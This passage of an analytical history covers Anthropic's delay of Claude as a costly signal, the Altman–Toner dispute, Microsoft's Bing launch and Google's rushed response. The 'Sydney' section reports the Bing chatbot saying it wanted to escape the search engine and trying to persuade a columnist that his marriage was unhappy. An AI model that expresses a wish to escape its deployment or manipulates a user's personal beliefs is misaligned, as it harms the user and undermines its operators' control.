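Outsiders can't observe a company's intentions, so they have to infer them from what it does. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) explains this with examples from biology. A gazelle that sees a predator may jump high in the air. A slow gazelle can't easily do this, so the jump is fairly good evidence that the animal isn't worth chasing. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have the same colours and get the same protection. A signal that is easy to fake can still work if sending it requires a sacrifice that honest senders can bear. By this reasoning, a public statement about safety is weak evidence, because any company can issue one. Holding back a finished product is stronger evidence, because a company that cared only about growth would have to give some up.

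In October 2023 Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied this idea to AI companies in *Decoding Intentions*. It was a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and most of it concerned how governments could read each other's intentions. The third author was Toner, who still sat on OpenAI's board. In its summary of the brief, CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. The authors distinguish four ways of paying:

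- **Tying hands:** the sender makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** the sender pays at the start, for example by building facilities to test AI models.
- **Installment costs:** the sender commits itself to paying later.
- **Reducible costs:** the sender pays at the start but can earn the money back, depending on what it does next.

*Decoding Intentions* treats Anthropic's delay of Claude as an example of installment costs, which can't be offset over time. Anthropic held the model back until another company released a similar one, and lost possible revenue by doing so. The paper argues that this made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible and showed that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". According to the paper, Anthropic was trying to promote good norms in the industry and didn't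 expect to recover its losses through a larger market share.

*Decoding Intentions* was more critical of OpenAI. The system card that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in March 2023 was well received by researchers interested in the model's risks. But the paper judged that it had failed as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company's other actions, above all the release of ChatGPT, had overshadowed it. The paper accepted that OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a quiet research preview, and supposed that the company had skipped such detailed testing because other customers were already using GPT-3.5, the model behind it. But after the release, rivals tried to speed up or get around their own safety reviews, which the paper found strikingly similar to the race to the bottom that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid.

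I find the analysis of OpenAI in *Decoding Intentions* more convincing than its analysis of Anthropic. A signal has to reach somebody, and the firm whose behaviour mattered most in the autumn of 2022 was OpenAI. Its staff heard a rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot, the opposite of the message that *Decoding Intentions* credits Anthropic with sending. Anthropic did not explain itself in public until March 2023, when the race was already under way. The delay also doesn't fit the definition of a costly signal very well, because Anthropic had made no promise about Claude and so had nothing to back down from.

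Several participants on AI safety forums later took the decision to hold Claude back as an implied promise that Anthropic would build the most capable models for research but release only its second-best. Then, in March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model available to the public at the time. Other participants replied that Anthropic had only ever said it would stay at the frontier. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that signals can be noisy, and that companies may think about the costs of signaling differently from governments.

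Anthropic may also have recovered some of what it lost by delaying Claude. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety gave Amodei more credibility than Altman because he had withheld Claude, and a reputation like that helps with hiring and raising money. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". A sceptic could therefore class the delay as a reducible cost, or as an investment. But Anthropic could not have counted on this return in August 2022, because few people would have heard about the delay if OpenAI had not released a hit three months later.

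### Altman's complaint to Toner

Altman objected to the brief. On November 21, 2023, four days after OpenAI's board dismissed him, the New York Times reported on an email he had written to colleagues some weeks earlier. He said he had reprimanded Toner because the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. He thought the criticism was dangerous for the company, especially while the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI's use of data. Criticism from a director, he wrote, "carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the brief as an academic paper about how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of countries and companies that develop AI. Senior people at OpenAI then discussed whether to remove her.

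In the 2024 interview in which she said the board had learned of ChatGPT on Twitter, Toner also said that after the paper came out, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. This is her own account, given after she had lost her dispute with Altman.

Altman and Toner both had a point. Outsiders do give extra weight to a director who publicly ranks her own company below a competitor, and a regulator could quote her. But Toner wrote as a CSET researcher, for policymakers, and judging the company's conduct was part of the board's job. As the Times reported it, Altman complained about the damage to OpenAI and didn't say that the paper had the facts about ChatGPT or Claude wrong. So the quarrel is evidence about how he treated criticism from the board, but it doesn't help settle whether the paper was right about Anthropic.

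### Was it restraint?

Nearly everything known about the decision comes from Anthropic, mostly from Amodei. No outsider has published a memo or email from 2022 that shows why the company waited. When Kamath told Amodei that people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good, Amodei answered that they should look at what the company had done. Anthropic did keep Claude private, but that is less helpful for judging its reason, because a company with too few servers would have done the same.

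The delay also ended once a rival had launched. Amodei's explanation is at least consistent, because if Anthropic was waiting in order not to start a race, it had no reason to wait once somebody else had started one. But every later entrant can reason the same way, so a single launch is enough to free all of them to release. Anthropic opened Claude a week before Google opened Bard, which gave the other firms one more competitor to worry about. Amodei's explanation also doesn't account for the three and a half months between the launches of ChatGPT and Claude, since Anthropic could have released Claude in December. It was probably still getting Claude ready, which makes the point about infrastructure in the summary of Brown's interview more believable.

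If Anthropic had gone on waiting in March 2023, it would probably have had to abandon its plan to do safety research on the most capable models. It argued that many of the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models. Such research is expensive. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and he expected the leading models of 2024 to cost about $1 billion. A company with nothing to sell would have struggled to raise that much. So by 2023 Anthropic was under real pressure, and another firm's launch had created much of it. In that sense the race was largely imposed on Anthropic, though its founders had chosen a plan that required them to keep up.

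Some forum commenters suspect that word of Claude reached OpenAI while the model was still private and created pressure there. One guessed that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude, but gave this a probability of only about 30%. I know of no document or named witness that supports the guess, and it conflicts with OpenAI staff's statements that their chatbot grew out of a 2021 project. A narrower version, in which knowledge of Claude made OpenAI hurry out a chatbot it already had, fits the rumour inside the company much better.

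If that is what happened, Anthropic held its product back but did nothing to reassure its nearest competitor. It could have announced that it had a strong chatbot and would not be the first to release one, which CSET's "Decoding Intentions" would call tying its hands. That might have calmed OpenAI. It would also have told every other firm that such a chatbot existed and that Anthropic thought it powerful enough to hold back, which might itself have encouraged a race. I don't think it's obvious which course was better.

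The objection that Anthropic's existence adds to the race is harder to answer. OpenAI's executives feared Anthropic because some of their best researchers had left to found it. By 2023, Fortune was describing it as a huge competitor that had raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon. Perrigo reports that some critics credit Anthropic with important safety research but believe its frontier models still add to the competitive pressure. Anthropic acknowledged the danger in its 2023 statement, writing that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies through research meant to make them safer. It argues that a safety-minded company has to be near the frontier to study the models that matter and to influence other firms.

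Amodei's main example of that influence is the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, in which Anthropic promised not to release models above certain capability levels until it had adequate safeguards. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies followed within months. That is some evidence of influence, but Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Perrigo that such voluntary commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". Anthropic has continued to withhold models at times. Its president, Daniela Amodei, explained that it did not give all its customers its Mythos-class model because the model could have helped people carry out cyberattacks (McDowell 2026). These later decisions do not undo the pressure that Anthropic put on OpenAI in 2022, before it had a scaling policy for rivals to copy. It is a separate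 question whether the founders would have done more good by staying at OpenAI, where they would also have been improving its models.

### The price of waiting

Perrigo estimated that withholding Claude probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei said in 2026 that the company had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. Both were judging with hindsight. In August 2022 nobody knew what a chatbot was worth, and Meta's BlenderBot was failing to interest the public. If Anthropic expected a similar reception for Claude, it would have seemed to have little to lose by waiting. But if Amodei really feared an arms race, he must have expected Claude to have a large effect, so waiting would have looked expensive from the beginning.

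Amodei's account also matters for OpenAI, whose staff expected only a small trial. If it is accurate, someone who knew the technology as well as they did foresaw a race three months before the launch. But he is on record as saying so only afterwards, and a memo from the summer of 2022 would be stronger evidence than the later interviews.

Anthropic, a smaller and poorer company than OpenAI, kept a finished chatbot private for months and still went on to compete at the frontier. By the middle of 2024 it had raised more than $7 billion and employed about 500 people. Its success weakens any claim that OpenAI had to launch in November 2022 to survive.

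The comparison has limits because some of Anthropic's early investors may have been more patient than most. They had ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. They included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the crypto exchange FTX put in $500 million. Anthropic also raised much of its later money after ChatGPT had excited investors. If every firm had kept its chatbot private through 2023, Anthropic might have found it harder to pay for its next model.

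It's much harder to say what the delay did for anyone else. Amodei told Kamath that "the world probably gained a few months", which assumes that Claude would have had the same effect in August that ChatGPT had in November. Perhaps it would have, since Anthropic's team was in awe of it. But Anthropic was unknown and had little capacity to serve users, so few people might have noticed its chatbot, in which case the delay gained nothing. At most it gained about three months, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30.

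## Why did Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into Bing?

On February 7, 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Microsoft launched a version of its search engine, Bing, that ran on a newer and stronger model from OpenAI. OpenAI's staff had expected hardly anyone to notice ChatGPT, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the Wall Street Journal on the day of the Bing launch that "a new race is starting" (quoted in Gruber, 2023). He added that Google dominated search and that he was excited for users to have a choice at last.

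### What a small share of search was worth

At the launch, Bing had just over 3% of the search market and Google had almost 93%, according to StatCounter estimates in Windows Central's *Microsoft doesn't need to catch up to Google to make billions*. Microsoft had spent heavily to reach even that share, and Nadella later testified that it had put $100 billion into Bing, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft has invested $100 billion in Bing, says Satya Nadella* (2023).

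Even a small gain in search would have been worth a lot to Microsoft. Its finance chiefs, Amy Hood and Phil Ockenden, explained the figures to investors that afternoon on a call that Microsoft published as *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023). Advertisers had spent over half a trillion dollars online in 2022, about 40% of it on search, which made search a market of roughly $200 billion. Each percentage point of that market was a $2 billion opportunity. Microsoft's whole advertising business, including LinkedIn, brought in nearly $18 billion a year, so one more point would have increased it by about a ninth.

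Written answers cost more to generate than a page of links, which also favoured Microsoft because it handled far fewer searches than Google. Keith Weiss, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked Hood about this cost on the call. He had heard Altman talk of a couple of cents per query, and people make about 10 billion searches a day. At two cents each, a chat answer to every search in the world would cost about $73 billion a year. Given their market shares, Google would pay about $68 billion of that and Microsoft about $2 billion, roughly what Microsoft would earn from one extra point of share. These totals are too high, because many searches don't need a written answer and Hood expected costs to fall. But Google's bill would be about thirty times Microsoft's at any price per answer.

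Google also had far more advertising revenue at risk. Ockenden conceded that people might see fewer ads in the new Bing, though he thought each would be worth more. Microsoft was risking a small business on this, whereas Google would have been risking its main one. Nadella made the same point in Fortt Knox's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on Why the AI Push is His Most Important*, saying that he only had to win one user at a time, that each would bring in extra profit, and that he had never felt so "liberated". He also complained that Google made more money on Windows than all of Microsoft did.

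Microsoft could gain from disrupting the search market even if few people switched to Bing. If Google had to add chat to its search engine to keep its users, its costs would rise and it would have less to spend on competing with Microsoft elsewhere.

### The 2019 email and the fear of becoming IBM

Microsoft partnered with OpenAI partly because it was worried about Google. In June 2019, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, and he and Nadella discussed how far behind the company had fallen (*Thoughts on OpenAI*, 2019). Scott admitted that he had dismissed OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, while they competed to build systems that played games. He took them more seriously once they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy.

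Scott's example was BERT, a Google language model. Even with the design to work from, Microsoft needed about six months to train its own 340-million-parameter version because its infrastructure was inadequate. Google had had BERT for at least six months before that, which gave it a year's head start in putting the model into products. Scott saw the results in Google Search, which had jumped ten percentage points on one question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked, and in Gmail, where auto-complete was getting "scarily good". He concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale", meaning the size of the machine learning models it could train.

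Nadella copied Hood into his reply the same day, writing that the email explained "why I want us to do this". Microsoft announced its first $1 billion investment in OpenAI the following month. The exchange became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google, and Confino (2024) described it as what ultimately started Microsoft's AI investment. That may be slightly too strong, since Nadella's wording suggests he already wanted the deal and welcomed the argument for it. Most of the email's four pages are redacted, so the full reasoning isn't available.

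The email is good evidence that Microsoft was under pressure in 2019. But Scott was worried about the company's ability to train large models, which investing in OpenAI addressed. None of the visible text is about beating Google to a chatbot.

By 2022 Nadella was also worried about OpenAI itself. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Musk's lawyer produced an email from April 2022 in which Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let the young Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. GeekWire reported Nadella's testimony that Microsoft couldn't build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so its own AI teams went short of computing power. He said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and that he wanted Microsoft to have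 access to the resulting technology. Having made that bargain, Microsoft had a strong reason to put the technology into its own products quickly.

Microsoft also stood to gain much more from its investment in OpenAI than from a point or two of search advertising. Quartz (2026) put Microsoft's total investment in OpenAI at more than $13 billion, most of it from the 2023 round. In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, projected a $92 billion return on that $13 billion in a memo to the company's directors. Nadella confirmed the figure in court, adding that the return could just as easily have been zero. A much-discussed Bing would help to sell OpenAI's technology to Microsoft's cloud and office customers. Hood told investors that she was "less focused" on which of these businesses the growth would come from, because all of them would run on the same infrastructure.

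According to GeekWire, Microsoft was already preparing the $10 billion investment in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft's search team has written that OpenAI showed them its next model in the summer of 2022, and that seeing the model inspired their work on Bing. ChatGPT's popularity may have made Microsoft hurry, but the project began before ChatGPT's release. The early plans for the investment also make it less likely that OpenAI rushed out its chatbot to get Microsoft's money.

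### February 7, 2023

Microsoft added the model to Bing and its web browser, Edge. Bass (2023) described the aim as gaining ground on Google by being first to offer conversational answers in search. A user could type a request in ordinary language, such as asking for a trip plan. The model turned the request into web searches and used current information from Bing's results in its reply. The user could then ask follow-up questions or have the chatbot draft an email or a poem.

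Hood said only that the model was more powerful than ChatGPT, and Microsoft later confirmed, in March, that it was GPT-4. People with early access to the new Bing had therefore been using GPT-4 up to five weeks before OpenAI released it. OpenAI had wanted a gap between releasing the chat interface and the stronger model so that people could get used to the interface first. Microsoft's launch shortened that gap from fifteen weeks to ten, at least for those with early access.

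Microsoft did restrict access to the new Bing, opening it to a limited group with a waiting list for everyone else. Hood said that it would reach millions of people over the following weeks. Nadella also talked about safety at the launch, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Microsoft CEO says it's important for AI to have 'human preferences'*.

Nadella's interview with The Verge that week became better known. Fortune (2023) quoted him calling Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and saying he hoped Microsoft's work would make it come out and show that it could dance. He added, "I want people to know that we made them dance," and Business Insider quoted the rest of the sentence, "and I think that'll be a great day."

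Nadella's remark is fairly read as a stated wish to provoke Google, since he named the company, hoped it would respond publicly and asked for the credit. Some of this was the showmanship usual at launches. But Microsoft also had a financial reason to want a response, because it could profit from Google's difficulties as well as from Bing's growth. Investors expected a response. On the call, Mark Murphy of JPMorgan said he thought competitive responses to ChatGPT would arrive "in the coming days and weeks".

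Nadella cannot take all the credit for Google's response. Google had declared an emergency over ChatGPT in December and announced Bard the day before his event, so Microsoft added to pressure that OpenAI had already created.

### Sydney

On February 10, Fortune (2023) suggested that the failure of Tay, the chatbot Microsoft withdrew in 2016, might have helped the company get this far. Within a week, the new chatbot was in trouble too. In a long conversation with New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it claimed that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him, and that he was not happily married. Sydney was a code name Microsoft had given the chatbot years earlier. Other users had similar exchanges, and Microsoft and OpenAI hurried to reassure the public (Fortune, 2023).

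Microsoft first answered that the tool was still under development. In a blog post quoted in AllSides' *Microsoft Defends New Bing, Says AI Chatbot Upgrade Is Work in Progress* (2023), the company called it "not a replacement or substitute for the search engine". Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns (a turn is one message and its reply), then gradually raised the limit over the following months.

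Capping the length of conversations was a crude but sensible remedy. Microsoft steered the chatbot partly with a "metaprompt" (Microsoft, 2023), a set of standing instructions added to the conversation where users could not see them. The model then continued the combined text of the instructions and the conversation. In a short chat, the instructions made up much of that text. After dozens of messages about the chatbot's hidden desires, they were only a small part of it, and the model was most likely to produce more of the same. This probably explains why the strange behaviour appeared mostly in long conversations. Some forum commenters have also guessed that Microsoft received GPT-4 before OpenAI had tuned it and did its own, weaker tuning, but neither company has confirmed this.

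Scott defended the episode as testing in the open, arguing that a laboratory would not have revealed such behaviour. The argument has some merit, as it did when OpenAI made it for ChatGPT, but it is less convincing here because users in India had already revealed the behaviour.

### The tests in India

Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that Microsoft had been testing Sydney publicly there in November 2022, and that users had complained of similar behaviour then. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models", and had used the lessons in its work on the new Bing. The statement did not mention GPT-4. In June 2024 Roose reported in the New York Times, relying on a former OpenAI employee, that the 2022 tests had included GPT-4, which was unreleased at the time and had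 not yet passed a safety review. According to Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress who wrote to Altman about the report, Microsoft first denied the tests and then reversed itself.

Microsoft had helped to design the review it skipped. In an October 2023 account of its safety policies, it said that it and OpenAI ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, with processes dating from 2021. The board was meant to review any model above a certain level of capability before its first release, or before another company put it into a product. Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that had gone through the review, and didn't mention the test in India. Windows Central, summarising a later Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that people saw the test as a major breach of confidence.

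The direct harm appears to have been small. Nobody has shown that the tests injured anyone, and it isn't clear whether the users who complained in November were talking to GPT-4 or to an older model. The breach matters more as evidence of how well the safeguard worked. The two companies had set up a board so that commercial teams couldn't decide on their own when a new model was ready, and in the first case outsiders can check, a commercial team made that decision itself.

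Microsoft went ahead despite a second warning. Before the launch, OpenAI had advised it to go slowly in putting GPT-4 into Bing, because reducing the inaccurate and strange answers could take time, according to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report summarised by Lokmat Times (2023). OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to want its own product to come first, since the two companies were by then competing for some of the same users, but its advice was right.

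### What Bing gained

Usage grew at first. Nadella told investors that Bing had more than 100 million daily users by April 2023 (PYMNTS, *Microsoft Points to a 'Generational Shift' In Web Search Triggered By OpenAI*, 2023). By July, people had held over a billion chats with it, according to Search Engine Journal (2023).

Bing's share of search hardly moved. In October 2023, eight months after the launch, Nadella testified for the government in the antitrust case against Google and still put Bing's share at about 3%. Axios' *Microsoft CEO decries "vicious cycle" of Google search dominance* (2023) reported that, when asked about his predictions from February, he called them "the exuberance of someone who has like 3% share" and said he had hoped for perhaps 3.5%. That extra half point would have been worth about $1 billion a year by Ockenden's figure. Naishadham (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya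 Nadella takes the stand against Google*, took the testimony as an admission that even ChatGPT hadn't helped.

Nadella had a reason to play Bing down. Its failure to grow, even with OpenAI's widely discussed technology, supported the government's argument that Google kept its position by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) noted that playing Bing down suited Microsoft's interest in court. He may have exaggerated his pessimism about Bing's future, but he had little room to understate its market share, because outside firms measure it and StatCounter had found about the same figure in February.

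### Competition as a defence

Microsoft can reasonably defend its launch by arguing that Google had faced almost no competition in search for years and that users benefit when somebody challenges a monopolist. The Justice Department's case against Google supports this defence. Alba and Nylen (2023) reported the government's theory that Google was far ahead in generative AI but held the technology back for fear of losing its search monopoly. As evidence, the government cited how quickly Google produced its own tools once Microsoft had entered the race. Google's executives testified that they had been slow because the technology was powerful and dangerous. If the government was right, Microsoft's launch gave hundreds of millions of people something useful that Google had been keeping from them to protect its profits.

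Some of this is probably true. Google had a commercial interest in waiting, so its caution is weak evidence that waiting was right. But Nadella's own testimony in October 2023 weakens the claim that the new Bing gave users a choice. The American Economic Liberties Project's *"It's Not the Open Web, It's the Google Web" Says Microsoft CEO* (2023) quotes him as saying of search, "The entire notion that people have choice is complete bogus." People did gain a choice between several chatbots, but largely because of ChatGPT, which was free and public before the new Bing existed.

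The second half of the defence is that a company can compete hard and still be careful. That is true in general, and Microsoft could point to the waiting list, the metaprompt and the quick cap on conversations. The Decoder set out both sides soon after Sydney appeared. Smith had written that technologies like AI "require new rules of the road". Microsoft launched before anyone had written those rules, though the launch might have led governments to write them sooner.

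However, Microsoft could have taken more precautions and still given users a competitor to Google. It already had the complaints from India, so it could have capped conversations from the first day. It could also have taken the GPT-4 tests to the safety board first. These steps would have taken some time, and Microsoft might have lost its place as the first company to put a chatbot into a major search engine.

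### Did Microsoft have to launch?

Microsoft had workable alternatives. Bing was profitable and its revenue was growing faster than the market. Microsoft's operating profit was $24.3 billion in the quarter it reported in July 2023, so it could have done without a few hundred million dollars of search advertising. It could have waited five weeks for OpenAI to release GPT-4, or added the technology to its office software first. Nadella had wanted something to show for Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI, but he already had GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built with OpenAI and on sale before ChatGPT came out.

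The pressure on Microsoft was also weak. Google did have a lead in 2019, which Microsoft hadn't created, but by February 2023 Microsoft had access to a better model than any Google had released, and Google had no chatbot open to the public. Nadella's fear of missing a change of platform was more serious, because a company that arrives late can find that customers have already settled on another product. That was a good reason to invest in OpenAI and build something with its models, but it does less to explain the launch date, since Google was further from launching than Microsoft was. On the day of the launch, Hood told investors that Microsoft was "going to have fun innovating at a fast pace in search", which suggests that rivals had not forced that pace on it.

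Microsoft therefore chose to compete with Google, and did so more knowingly than OpenAI had. OpenAI's executives apparently never asked how launching ChatGPT would affect Google, while Nadella had considered the new Bing's effect on Google and looked forward to it.

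## How much choice did Google have?

Microsoft earned so little from search that Nadella could risk that income, but Google depended on search. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $283 billion in revenue in 2022, according to 9to5Google (2023). In the last quarter of that year, according to Alphabet's published figures, search brought in $42.6 billion of $76 billion in revenue, or 56%, and advertising of all kinds brought in 78%. The division that includes search made an operating profit of $21.1 billion, while the cloud computing division and the company's experimental ventures both lost money. If people started taking their questions elsewhere, Alphabet had no other profitable division to rely on.

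Google therefore has a better claim than OpenAI or Microsoft that the race was imposed on it.

### The threat as it looked in December 2022

A search engine answers a question with a page of links, and Google earns money when people click on the paid ones. ChatGPT answered the question directly. Grant (2023) wrote in the New York Times article *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* that ChatGPT looked like the first notable threat to Google's search business in decades. It also grew fast, reaching more than 30 million users by early February.

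Waiting looked risky because companies can use feedback from users to improve a chatbot. Noam Shazeer, who had left Google to found Character.AI, told the Washington Post that engagement rose by more than 30% the first time he used such feedback to improve his product (The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the interview). If OpenAI was collecting feedback from millions of people while Google tested in private, Google could expect to fall further behind each month.

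Google was also losing the people who could build a competitor. In about a year, researchers had left to start Cohere, Adept, Inflection AI and other companies working on language models. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive, was running Neeva, a search start-up that was building a chat interface. David Ha, who had just left Google for the company behind Stable Diffusion, warned on Twitter that Google might be remembered for training a generation of researchers who applied the technology elsewhere. D. Sivakumar, a former research director who had also co-founded a start-up, called this a "moment of significant vulnerability for Google", as quoted in *ChatGPT, an OpenAI product could be the first real threat in decades* (2023).

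Investors had reasons to worry too. Alphabet's shares lost 40% of their value in 2022, and its search revenue in the last quarter was 1.6% lower than a year before. Most of this had nothing to do with ChatGPT, which existed for only the last month of the year. Advertisers were spending less, and a Google executive had said in July that young people were turning to TikTok and Instagram to look things up. But because Google's main business had stopped growing, a new competitor was harder to ignore.

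The best-informed outsiders weren't predicting disaster, though. On December 12, Brian Nowak, Morgan Stanley's lead analyst on Alphabet, described a pessimistic case in which language models replaced Google as people's way into the internet, but he didn't believe it. He thought that Google would keep improving search, that it had similar models, and that it would be hard for any new product to change people's habits.

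### Why Google had held back

At a company-wide meeting in early December, one of the most popular questions from Google's staff was whether the company had missed an opportunity, given how long it had had LaMDA, its own conversational model. According to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2022), Pichai and Jeff Dean, the longtime head of Google's AI division, answered that Google could do similar things but that a mistake would do it more harm, because people have to be able to trust its answers. Dean said that Google had much more "reputational risk" and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". He didn't think the technology was ready for a broad release, because when the models were unsure of something, they might produce false statements, such as that elephants lay the largest eggs.

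James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, said much the same outside the company. He told a conference that month that the technology carried "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*).

This was a good argument, but a limited one. Altman could tell users that it would be a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important. Google couldn't easily say that about search, which billions of people rely on. A chatbot that gets one medical question in twenty wrong will do more harm in Google search than on a new website that people are trying for fun.

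But protecting its reputation also served Google's own interests, and some former staff explained its caution less generously. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company pushed her out in December 2020 over a paper that criticised large language models. She told the Post that Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. Current employees also said that a single answer leaves less room for ads than a page of links, and that Google might be liable if the answer was harmful or plagiarised. The hosts of Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast, called Google's position an innovator's dilemma, the business theorist Clayton Christensen's term for the difficulty an established firm has in adopting a new technology that would reduce its profits. The government's lawyers made a similar argument in the antitrust case.

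Each explanation fits Google's decision to keep its chatbot private before ChatGPT, so the change afterwards is a better test. If worry about false answers had been the main obstacle, it should have held Google back about as much in March 2023 as in December 2022, because the model behind Bard was still a version of LaMDA. Fear of bad publicity, by contrast, should have eased once the public had seen a chatbot make mistakes and forgiven it. Pichai made a similar point to Wired in September 2023, saying that Google "could do more after people had seen how it works", according to OnMSFT's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai’s response to Satya Nadella’s ‘we made Google dance’* (2023). And if Google had been protecting its ads, its incentive would have reversed, since it now needed a chatbot to keep its users. The managers may well have been sincere about accuracy, but the timing suggests that publicity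 and money mattered more.

In a December 2025 talk, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company "for sure messed up". He said it did not take the transformer seriously when its researchers published the design, and that it spent too little on computing power. "We were too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things," he added. He didn't mention ads, though a university celebration was an unlikely place to do so. His account makes Google's restraint look partly like neglect.

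Employees gave a similar account in *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), an April 2023 Bloomberg report reprinted by Insurance Journal. The report drew on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. One former employee said that engineers could hardly get access to Google's most advanced models before the code red, so they tried out ideas on other companies' models. Two others said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for cloud customers and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Google had kept LaMDA from the public mostly by not turning it into a product, rather than through a strict review that LaMDA kept failing, so its checks were already fairly weak when it decided to hurry.

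### The code red

The New York Times reported Google's code red on December 21, three weeks after ChatGPT came out. According to Li's summary of the report, *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT*, Google moved staff from its research, Trust and Safety and other departments to work on new AI products until a conference expected in May. It was considering capping its prototypes at 500,000 users. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022), it might also release some of them to small groups under lower safety standards, with a warning that they could produce false or offensive statements.

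Pichai later said, "I did not issue a code red," in an interview from the end of March, transcribed in Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023). He added that other people had probably sent emails using the phrase, and that he was certainly asking teams to move with urgency. This contradicts the Times, which had reported in January that he declared the code red himself. The contradiction makes little difference, because he didn't deny that Google had reorganised its work around AI.

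Google's standards began to change in the same month. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, called a meeting of the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles. Google scores its products in several categories before release. Gennai said that engineers would still have to reach 100% in some categories, such as child safety, but that the company might not have time to wait for perfection in others. "On 'fairness,'" she said, using Google's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something." Bloomberg's sources also said that Google's leaders believed the public would forgive a product's flaws if the company called it an "experiment".

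When Gennai said this, Microsoft had not yet shown the new Bing, and OpenAI's latest figure for ChatGPT was a million or two users. Google had lowered its standard for releasing AI products before it could tell how much business it might lose.

In December Pichai also invited Page and Brin, who had spent little time at Google since giving up their daily roles in 2019, to several meetings with executives. Grant reports that they reviewed the company's AI strategy, approved plans, and suggested ways to add chatbot features to search. Pichai told Hard Fork that he called them because they had always said to call whenever he needed them. Page and Brin together held just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares with extra voting rights. Other shareholders could sell and drive the share price down, but they could not remove Pichai for moving too slowly if the founders backed him.

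### Twenty products and a "recalibrated" risk

By January 20, 2023, Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year and demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features, Grant reported, citing a slide presentation and two people who knew the plans. The presentation also described a fast-track review, the "Green Lane", which pushed staff who check products for fairness and ethics to approve AI products more quickly. Google would also look for ways to let product teams review their own work.

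The Times reported that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take in releasing the technology. Only the word "recalibrate" comes from the presentation; the rest is the newspaper's paraphrase. The word can hardly have meant taking less risk, since the slides also included a fast track and self-review. Altman tweeted that it obviously meant "increase" and called the change disappointing, without mentioning that his own company's launch had prompted it.

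Pichai defended the Green Lane on the Hard Fork podcast as a way to reduce bureaucracy. He said that bottlenecks form when many parts of a large company move at once, and that removing them is different from weakening the work on safety, to which Google's commitment was "unwavering". Large companies do have unnecessary delays, and the name "Green Lane" doesn't prove that anyone skipped a useful check. But Gennai had already told her reviewers to expect compromises on the scores themselves, which removing bottlenecks doesn't explain.

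On the day the Times published its report, Alphabet announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, roughly 6% of its staff. The team working on responsible AI lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programs. The team's loss was small, but Google was about to ask it to review more products in less time.

### Bard

On February 2, Pichai promised investors "AI-driven leaps we're about to unveil in Search and beyond" (Alphabet, 2023). Four days later, the day before Microsoft's event for the new Bing, he announced Bard, which he called an "experimental conversational A.I. service" (Fortune, 2023). Google probably chose the date to announce before Microsoft, but Pichai's promise to investors means that it had already been planning to show something soon.

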